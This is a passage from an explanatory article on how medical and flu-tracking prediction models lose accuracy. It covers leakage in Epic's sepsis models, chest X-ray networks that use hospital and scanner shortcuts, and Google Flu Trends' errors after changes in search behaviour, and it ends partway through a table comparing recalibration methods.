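Patients' records contain less data early in a hospital stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues divided the cases into five groups by the amount of data available. The model did worse before treatment in every group, but the gap was smaller for patients with more data.

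They also built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15 between the same two points. If any model would lose 0.09 by having to predict earlier, then timing explains about three-fifths of the Epic model's drop, and the remaining 0.06 may reflect its use of orders and treatments.

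That split is rough. Nursing scores can contain a nurse's own suspicion, in which case the comparison model leaks too and 0.06 is too low. But the Epic model may depend more on laboratory results, which are scarce early in a stay for reasons unrelated to leakage, and that would make 0.06 too high.

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that taking the highest score from each stay tends to give longer stays a higher value, because they contain more scores. In the Michigan data, patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86 hours, so counting the whole stay makes the model look better. But patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours. Cutting off their scores at that point gives them far fewer chances of a high score than patients without sepsis, whose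 scores continue until they leave.

In an extreme case, a useless model outputs a random number every 20 minutes. It produces 15 numbers for a patient with sepsis who is scored for five hours, and 258 for a patient without sepsis who is scored for 86 hours. The highest of the 273 numbers belongs to the patient with sepsis only 15 times in 273, so the AUROC is 0.055 instead of 0.5. Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the distortion in Michigan must have been far smaller. Still, the scoring method probably explains some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.62, and it may explain some of the further fall to 0.47. The comparison model is useful here because the same distortion affects both models.

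Even so, the first version worked poorly as an early warning system. Before the first sign of treatment, it flagged only one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 95% of the patients it flagged never developed it.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write that one likely reason for the first version's poor results was its use of antibiotics as a feature, and that the revision addressed earlier concerns about the model's methods. The new version combines many decision trees, and each hospital system can adjust it to its own past records. It can still learn from what staff do, because its inputs include medications and procedures, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of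 a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range was 0.80 to 0.90, and no site lost more than 0.03. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before sepsis onset and did worse than the new one at every site. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

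Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, so its scores could not influence what doctors ordered. Its AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 visits and did not fall when they used only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order, although they report in their discussion that the model had no significant loss of performance before doctors recognized sepsis.

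Besides leakage, a likely explanation for the drop of 0.14 is that the analysis covered a different mix of patients. Another measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis. It depends on how many of the flagged patients really have sepsis, so it usually rises when sepsis is more common in the group. Sepsis would be more common if the analysis mostly kept patients for whom doctors had ordered a lactate test. Such patients are sicker and more alike, and therefore harder to rank. The model's AUROC was also 0.75 among patients who entered hospital through the emergency department, with no restriction on the timing of predictions.

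It is unwise to compare the new version's 0.89 with the old version's 0.62 because the two evaluations covered different patients. In about 68% of the visits at Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department. Fewer than 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the very ill. The Michigan evaluation of the first version covered only patients admitted to hospital.

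The test at four health systems is fairer because both versions of the model scored the same patients. But the hospitals had adjusted the new version to their own records, while the old version used fixed weights from elsewhere. Local adjustment helps a model learn a hospital's ordering habits, which reduces errors caused by differences between hospitals but not errors caused by later changes in those habits.

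### When doctors' orders define the outcome

Another weakness of these evaluations is how they define sepsis. The new version is designed to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a widely used research definition that requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Hospital databases have no field for suspicion, so Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if doctors took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period.

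A patient whose sepsis nobody recognizes or treats therefore counts as not having it. If the model flags that patient, the evaluation counts a false alarm, even though an early warning should find such patients. The number of recorded cases can also change while the number of patients with sepsis stays the same. If 100 patients on a ward have sepsis and doctors culture and treat 80, the records contain at most 80 cases. If the doctors start culturing and treating all 100, the recorded rate rises by a quarter.

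Alerts can also be self-fulfilling, because a doctor who sees a high score may order a culture and start antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility and give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the hospitals adopted the new version, and the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts. The second reason is weaker, since the old alerts could have influenced the historical rates in the same way.

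The new version's scores also depend on how quickly staff run a complete blood count. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless the result is available. Because of this rule, Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who met the sepsis definition before the model had produced a usable score. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at each site, with the highest share at Michigan.

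### Removing the record of care

If sepsis models mainly measure how intensively staff are caring for a patient, they should perform much worse without that information. In 2026, researchers tested this prediction. They had publicly registered their hypotheses and thresholds on March 11, before they had access to the data, so they could not choose thresholds to suit their results.

Their main test used 65,241 adult intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. Removing features reflecting the intensity of care lowered the AUROC by only 0.003, and a model using biological features reached 0.901. The care features alone reached 0.660 in the main analysis, below the registered threshold of 0.70. A more flexible model reached 0.729 with the same features, but the researchers had not chosen it as their main test. None of their four registered predictions held, and they concluded that the models at this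 hospital were detecting real biological signals.

This result is compatible with the 0.912 that ordering patterns achieved for sepsis in the same database, because the two analyses covered different patients and used different features. The ordering models used admissions from the whole hospital, where a sudden burst of tests stands out. In intensive care, almost everyone gets frequent tests, so the number of tests is less informative. The overall intensity of care is also a cruder measure than a record of which tests staff ordered and when.

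Adding orders to results raised the AUROC for sepsis by 0.002 in the hospital-wide study, and removing care features lowered it by a similar amount, 0.003, in the intensive care study. Most of the information in the record of care is also available elsewhere in the patient's data.

A model with access to both may still rely on the orders. In the hospital-wide model that used both, ordering patterns accounted for an estimated 18% to 41% of the features' total contribution to sepsis predictions, depending on the type of patient. For patients who had abnormal results and many orders, the orders contributed more than the results.

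A model can rely on a feature it does not need. Suppose a high lactate result and a repeat lactate order always occur together in the training data, and a model adds one point to a patient's score for each. If developers remove the order and retrain, the new model gives two points for the result and loses no accuracy. But if they keep the original model and the hospital stops repeating lactate tests, every patient with a high result gets one point instead of two. So a drop of 0.003 after removing features is a good reason to leave them out, since the model performs almost as well without them, but it does not show that a model that still uses them is safe from changes in ordering.

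The preregistered study also included exploratory tests on other databases. In eICU, which covers 136,864 intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals, removing the care features lowered the model's score by 0.076. The researchers suggest that the intensity of care may matter more at community hospitals than at a leading academic centre.

Pooling data from many hospitals could produce the same result in another way. Suppose one hospital tests its patients every hour and records sepsis in 20% of them, while another tests every four hours and records it in 5%. Within each hospital, patients with and without sepsis are tested equally often. In the combined data, frequent testing predicts sepsis because it indicates which hospital the patient is in. Measuring the effect of removing care features separately within each hospital would distinguish between the two explanations.

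### Whether changes in practice have made the models worse

The evidence that the first Epic model relied on doctors' actions is fairly good. The model used antibiotics as a feature, and it lost more accuracy than the comparison model when evaluators removed predictions made after treatment began. But its AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.47 differ only in the period from which the evaluators took predictions. The hospital, the years, the model and the ordering policy were the same. The result shows that the model was of little use to doctors who had not yet noticed the sepsis, but it does not show a loss of accuracy after a distribution shift.

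Models that moved between hospitals with different habits may show such a loss. Do and colleagues applied a sepsis model trained on MIMIC-IV, without retraining, to 40,132 intensive care admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next six hours fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The model's inputs included an indicator of whether each of its 52 clinical and demographic features was missing, and the researchers warn that such indicators may encode the practices of a particular hospital.

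Different ordering habits in Berlin may well have contributed to the drop, but the patients and treatments also differed. The outcome was defined differently too. The Berlin data contained no culture results, so Do and colleagues inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. They did not measure how much each difference contributed to the loss. Testing a version trained without the missing-value indicators would help show their effect, because that version should lose less accuracy in Berlin if the indicators caused much of the drop.

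Other models have performed better at new hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from Duke University's health system in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. Emergency departments see many patients who clearly do not have sepsis, which raises any model's AUROC, but the result shows that a sepsis model can still perform well at a new hospital.

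The first Epic model's scores also varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The evaluations differed in which predictions they counted and how they identified sepsis, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of moving the model from one hospital to another. The bottom of the range matches the Michigan figure for predictions made before treatment, and the same model scored 0.87 on the same patients when predictions from the whole stay counted. The top of the range matches an evaluation that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes.

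Ordering habits are only one possible reason the model's performance differs between hospitals, even when evaluators ask the same question at each one. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. These patient differences could lower the AUROC even if every doctor ordered tests in the same way.

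The Covid-19 pandemic changed both the patients and their care within the same hospitals. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the first Epic model produced very different numbers of alerts for patients with and without Covid-19, but ranked patients about equally well in both groups. More alerts can overwhelm staff even if the AUROC stays the same, but based on the 3 a.m. blood test example, we would expect the ranking to collapse, and it did not. The pandemic also changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of ordering. A cleaner test would come from a hospital that changed its rule for ordering cultures or lactate on a known date, kept the same model running, and checked a sample of patients for sepsis by a method that did not depend on those orders.

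## Chest X-ray models that learned which hospital took the image

Developers can find and delete test orders in their data because each order has its own column, but a chest X-ray has no such columns. Shrunk to the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, it is a grid of 50,176 brightness values, and a neural network builds its own features from these values during training. Some of those features may describe the lungs, but others may describe the scanner or how a technician positioned the patient.

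Details of how an X-ray was taken can predict disease. Staff take a portable scanner to patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, so traces of a portable scanner suggest serious illness. Technicians also place a small marker in the image to show left or right, and its style differs between hospitals. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, its marker style also predicts disease. The unstable cause is the referral pattern, which determines where patients with and without the disease have their X-rays.

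### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The table gives the AUROC of three neural networks on images not used in training.

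| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the mixed images, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Telling the hospitals apart improves a network's score on the mixed images, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and four in five of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image correctly orders 73% of random pairs of one pneumonia image and one other. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half and add another 13%. Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

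The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore overstates how much this network lost when tested on images from Indiana. It had the highest score of the three networks there, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, too few to rank the networks with confidence.

A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. Markers in the images were especially informative, but removing them would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

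A model trained at a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the make of scanner to help predict it.

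These results show that the images contain information about their source, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. The lower scores at other hospitals do not show this either. A network trained only at Mount Sinai cannot have learned to use the hospital as a feature, because the hospital never varied in its training data, yet its AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Differences between wards, patients and labels may all have contributed to the drop. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and the labelling software there counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

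### Varying the link between hospital and disease

Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia to test whether networks used it. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC at the two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
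|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did about equally well at the original hospitals and at Indiana when the hospital gave no information about pneumonia. When the hospital was highly informative, the AUROC rose by up to 0.16 at the original hospitals but not at Indiana. The Indiana scores fell, but their margins of error are wide and overlap.

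This is stronger evidence of reliance than an external test, which changes the scanners, patients and labelling methods all at once. Here the researchers kept those the same and changed only where the cases came from. That also changed which hospital's kind of pneumonia the network saw most often, but easier cases at one hospital are unlikely to explain the higher AUROC. It rose whichever hospital had more cases, and 0.899 is well above the 0.802 that a network reached on Mount Sinai patients alone.

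*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) measured the loss more cleanly in a similar experiment, using images from a single hospital, Stanford. The researchers chose training images so that fluid around the lungs was strongly associated with the patient's sex. A standard network had an AUROC of 0.985 on new images with the same association, 0.805 when they removed the association and 0.458, worse than chance, when they reversed it. There were no new scanners or labelling rules that could explain the drop.

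How much a model relies on a shortcut also depends on how strongly the shortcut is associated with disease in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that methods for removing shortcuts helped little when this association was moderate. When 95% of training patients with the confounding trait also had the disease, most methods raised AUROC by about 5 to 10 percentage points on test data where the association was reversed.

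### Covid-19 detectors with a perfect shortcut

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained Covid-19 detectors on positive images from one collection and negative images from another. An image's collection therefore perfectly predicted its label, and a detector could use any difference between the collections to tell positive images from negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with positive images from an online collection of 408 X-rays, mostly figures from scientific articles, and negative images from an NIH collection of 112,120. For comparison, they built a second dataset entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with positive images from a Covid-19 collection and negative images from PadChest, an older collection from one hospital.

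Networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Chance is 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and 60% in the second. Using data from one region did not prevent the problem.

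The researchers tested two other possible explanations for the drop, network size and differences in labeling. Performance fell just as much with simpler networks, so network size did not explain the drop. The labels differed because published figures tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19.

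The researchers then looked for the parts of the image that the networks used. Saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. Such maps can mislead, so the researchers also trained a pair of image generators to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of Covid-19, but they also changed markers and image borders. The detectors usually classified the altered images as the new class, which suggests that the changes included most of what the detectors used.

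The researchers got more direct evidence by editing one detail at a time. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted probability of Covid-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only slightly, to about 99%, so the network was using other information too. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. For each edit, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. These examples come from individual images, so they show that the network used the details but not how much its overall accuracy depended on them.

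Even the 0.76 and 0.70 may partly reflect shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient position occurred in both datasets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. A shortcut that works at every hospital causes no drop in performance on an external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It may then do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites similar findings for newer models trained on images paired with text.

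The Covid-19 detectors probably did little harm. In a 2021 account published by the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave judged clinical use "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one such model for unclear purposes. Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

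### When the patients' ages change

A patient's age affects how an image looks and can also cause disease, whereas a hospital's marker does not cause disease. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) show in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* that the two situations need opposite treatment. In both, the disease Y and a patient characteristic V affect the image or other measurement X.

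If V is also a cause of Y, as age can be, a model should use it. Suppose a disease affects 5% of younger and 30% of older patients, and a sign on the X-ray appears in 80% of sick and 20% of well patients at any age. Among patients with the sign, 46% have the disease at a hospital where half the patients are older, and 60% have it at a hospital where 90% are older. A model trained on images alone at the first hospital would therefore underestimate the risk at the second. But among patients with the sign, the risk is 17% for younger and 63% for older ones at both hospitals, so a model that also uses age remains correct. In general, P(Y | X, V) depends only on P(X | Y, V) and P(Y | V), and neither changes when only the distribution of V changes.

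Removing the effect of age from such a model's features can therefore make its predictions less accurate. When Dockès and colleagues did this with models that predicted whether people smoked, accuracy fell in every configuration they tried, including those in which the age mix had changed.

If V and Y are associated only through a common cause, and P(V | Y) changes, neither P(Y | X) nor P(Y | X, V) is stable. The five pneumonia sets fit this case, where V is the hospital and Y is pneumonia, because the overall rate of pneumonia stayed at 5% while the hospitals' shares of the cases changed. Blaas and colleagues show that adding V to a model in this case can make it less reliable, and that training the model to ignore V is better.

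The researchers tested the first case on 21,837 recordings of the heart's electrical activity by raising the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to 90%. Performance fell for most diagnoses, and adding age as an input helped only slightly and inconsistently. One possible reason is that disease affects the recordings much more than age affects the risk of disease. Heart problems may also be harder to recognise in older people, which would lower accuracy even for a model with the correct probabilities. The researchers had too few recordings from older patients to train a comparison model that could separate this effect from the effect of the shift.

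### Whether current models still encode the hospital

Recent networks can still identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of four public collections and standardised their size and compression. They cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markers usually appear. Their best network reached 99.3 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed and false identifications, when guessing would give about 25. It reached 99.0 from the heart and lung area alone and 88.6 from organ outlines alone. The outlines may reflect differences between patients as well as between scanners.

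Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also identified the source of images almost perfectly. They trained seven network designs to diagnose disease on each of four collections, and performance dropped substantially on the other three. But two radiologists who checked a sample of the labels often disagreed with those labels, so inconsistent labeling may account for part of the drop.

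Research on microscope images of tissue links errors more directly to the medical centre an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined large general-purpose models that turn tissue images into features for other models. Those features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. When a model built on them named the wrong cancer, the mistake was traceable to images of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of 20 such models that found none fully robust to differences between centres. Standardising stain colours and correcting the features for these differences did not eliminate the problem.

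Removing information about an image's source can help or hurt a model. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), a network trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back did better at another hospital. But in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026), when Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur made it harder to recover an image's source from a model's features, the features also became less useful for diagnosis. Their evidence about hospitals is indirect, because they had to infer the source from how the dataset's files were organised.

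A model that can recognise its training hospital does not always do worse at other hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on NIH images and compared its average AUROC at NIH with its average on each outside dataset, using the diagnoses the two datasets shared. The average fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. They suggest that the Hanoi labels, which five radiologists had agreed on, contained fewer errors than the NIH labels, which software had extracted from reports. Cleaner labels at a new hospital can therefore hide a loss caused by a shortcut, and noisier labels can exaggerate it.

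The network's cut-offs for reporting a disease transferred much worse than its rankings. With the cut-off chosen at NIH, it detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUROC for that diagnosis there was above 0.82. Stanford could recover many of the missed cases by choosing a new cut-off on its own labelled images.

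## Google Flu Trends and a search engine that kept changing

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Like the X-ray networks, which built their features from pixels, it chose its features automatically, in this case from 50 million search queries. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the same figure every week from doctors' reports, but one to two weeks late, while Google could count searches within about a day.

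### Choosing 45 queries out of 50 million

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how the system chose its queries. For each of the 50 million most common American queries, they calculated its share of all searches in a region each week. They then tested every query on its own to see how closely its share followed the CDC figure in nine regions over 128 weeks, which gave 1,152 data points. Finally they added up the best queries and found that the top 45 together gave the most accurate estimates. The finished model had a single feature, Q, the combined share of searches that used one of the 45 queries:

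log odds of a flu-like visit = β₀ + β₁ × (log odds of Q)

On 42 later weeks that the researchers had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures.

Flu makes people search and also makes them see a doctor, so searches predict doctor visits through a common cause, without causing them. The association depends on how people search when they are ill and how readily they seek care, and either can change. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that worried healthy people might search for flu during a pandemic, and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alarm, but they did not warn about changes to Google's own search engine.

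### A missed pandemic, then two years of overestimates

A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) report that flu-like illness peaked that spring at 2.7% of doctor visits nationally, while Flu Trends peaked at 1.5%, around its usual level for the season. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, but the Flu Trends estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

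Correlation can hide such errors because, like AUROC, it doesn't measure whether the estimates are at the right level. Olson and colleagues found that the national estimates explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures during the spring wave, even though they missed almost all of the outbreak. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report a correlation of only 0.29 for the same wave. They left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage, which probably explains much of the difference.

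Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, fell from 48% of the model's search volume to 17%, while searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%. The new model matched the spring wave well, but its training data included that wave. Its autumn estimates are better evidence of its accuracy, and they peaked at 7.1% nationally, compared with a true peak of 7.7%.

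Google Flu Trends later began to overestimate flu levels. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, its estimate was about 65% too high. The largest error came in the week of 13 January 2013, when it estimated 10.56%, compared with the CDC's 4.52%.

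The same team compared Flu Trends with two alternatives on weeks they had not used for fitting. Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311, so doctors' reports from weeks earlier predicted current flu better than Flu Trends did from current searches. A third model combined both sources and corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors. Its error was 0.232, a quarter lower than with CDC data alone. The searches still contained useful information about flu, but Flu Trends was converting them into estimates with an outdated formula.

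### How a search suggestion could raise a flu estimate

Lazer and colleagues argue that Google's changes to its search engine probably caused part of the error, and they cite two that Google announced. In June 2011 Google extended its lists of related searches, which might prompt someone who had searched for flu to search for treatments too. In February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Zeiger (2012), in *Improving health searches, because your health matters*, explained that people often searched for a condition after searching for its symptoms, which they could now do by clicking on a list.

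Suppose 400 people in a city search for "flu" every week, and 100 of them then search for "flu treatment", the only query the model counts. Google starts suggesting the second search, and 200 people make it. If β₁ is 1, an estimate of 2% rises to 3.9%, although no more people are ill. The unstable mechanism is P(search | illness), which Google's engineers changed to improve the search engine.

The evidence that this happened on a large scale is indirect. The researchers found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. But people worried by news about flu make the same searches. The announcements are also weak evidence. Provine (2011) illustrated the June change with Greek philosophers, Van Gogh's paintings and film casts, and did not mention flu. According to *Fresher related search suggestions* (Mukherjee and Westall, 2008),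 Google had been suggesting related searches since at least 2008. The February change came too late to explain an estimate that was already 65% too high in January.

The size of the error also counts against this explanation. Cold and flu remedies made up only 4% of the search volume in the 2009 model. If estimates rise in proportion to Q, remedy searches would have had to grow about seventeenfold to push an estimate up by 65% on their own. The published categories are too coarse to show where a query like "flu treatment" belonged, so this calculation weakens the explanation without ruling it out. Other changes may have mattered more. Google said in *The evolution of search in six minutes* (2011) that it made roughly 500 improvements to search in a typical year. With so many, some change will precede any error, so the timing of one announcement is weak evidence.

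### Rival explanations

Chance matches between the chosen queries and the flu data seem unlikely to explain the errors. If a query unrelated to flu had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting well enough, about 50 would turn up among 50 million. But Ginsberg and colleagues classified all 45 of their queries as related to flu or similar illnesses, and chance matches should have failed in the 42 weeks set aside for testing. They would also be unlikely to produce errors in the same direction for two years.

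Queries that track winter rather than flu are harder to catch, because testing them on another ordinary winter does not expose them. "High school basketball" was among the topics of the 55 queries just below the cut-off, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st. Even a query about illness can partly track winter, since other winter infections also cause bronchitis and pneumonia. This could explain why the model underestimated flu in spring 2009, when people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the official flu figures implied. Cook and colleagues suggest the season as one possible reason, but also that H1N1 may have led people to search less about complications. The season does not explain why the model's estimate was roughly right in one January and more than double the true figure in another.

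*Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google, concluded that heavy news coverage in 2012–13 had led worried people to search for flu. Google's software removed sudden spikes in searches, which usually last three to seven days, but it missed a surge that lasted the whole season. *When Google got flu wrong* (Butler, 2013) reported that several researchers suspected the same cause, and mentioned New York's declaration of a health emergency. That declaration cannot fully explain the error, because Flu Trends overstated the season's extra illness almost as much nationally (2.7-fold) as in New York City (3-fold).

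Google blamed news coverage for Flu Trends' overestimates. Lazer and colleagues object that the 2009 model had coped with the alarms over bird flu in 2005–06 and H1N1 in 2009. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Google had fitted the model to data from the first alarm and the first months of the second. The selection would have tended to drop queries that were very sensitive to those alarms, since they would have fitted the data badly. Their other objection is stronger, because Flu Trends' estimates were already far too high in 2011–12, before the coverage that Google blamed.

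Judging by Google's own figures, the error probably had more than one cause. When Copeland and colleagues retrained the same type of model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. The outdated formula therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the error of six percentage points. News coverage may explain the rest, but so may recent changes to the search engine, if one new season of data added to eight old ones was too little to correct for them. A lasting change in searching explains the long run of high estimates better than a burst of alarm does, though the exceptional error of January 2013 is easier to explain with the news.

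Several tests could separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance matches | Repeat the selection with invented flu curves | The chosen queries predict later weeks of the invented curves about as badly as the real queries predicted flu |
| Queries that track winter | Compare mild and severe flu winters, query by query | Searches rise equally in both |
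| News coverage | Compare regions with similar illness but different coverage | Errors are larger where coverage is heavier |
| Changes to search | Show new suggestions to a random half of users | Only that half makes more of the searches that the model counts |

Outsiders could attempt the news test with the published regional estimates, but the other tests require Google's query list or its search logs. Google had reason to keep the list secret, since searches for one of the real queries increased when the *New York Times* printed it in 2008. But the secrecy also meant that nobody outside the company could check which queries had drifted. Lazer and colleagues found that even the example queries Google had published were misleading, and that a file labelled as the 2009 model's past estimates actually contained the 2008 model's. Search behaviour was Flu Trends' only input, and Google kept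 changing the search engine, but it is still unknown how much of the lost accuracy those changes caused.

### Recalibration with fresh outcomes

Developers can correct a model for a change that nobody has explained if they soon learn the true outcomes. Suppose a redesign permanently doubles flu-related searches, so that the model estimates 4% when the truth is 2%. When the official figure arrives two weeks later, the developers can correct the error by halving all further estimates. This works whether the redesign, the news or a new slang term caused the error, as long as the cause persists.

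In *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*, Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) built a version of Flu Trends that gave each of 100 queries its own weight and refitted the weights every week, when new CDC figures came out. In 2012–13 the new version's typical error was 0.9 percentage points, against 2.2 for Flu Trends. It still overestimated the peak, at 7.7% instead of 6.1%, but changed its weights two weeks later. Its correlation with the official figures was slightly lower than that of Flu Trends (0.919 against 0.927), so here too correlation did not reflect a large difference in accuracy.

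Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, added past flu levels as features and trained only on the most recent two years. The table shows each method's error divided by the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure, so a value above 1 means the method was less accurate than this baseline.

| Flu season | Flu Trends | Weekly refitting of searches | ARGO (searches and past flu levels) |
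|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
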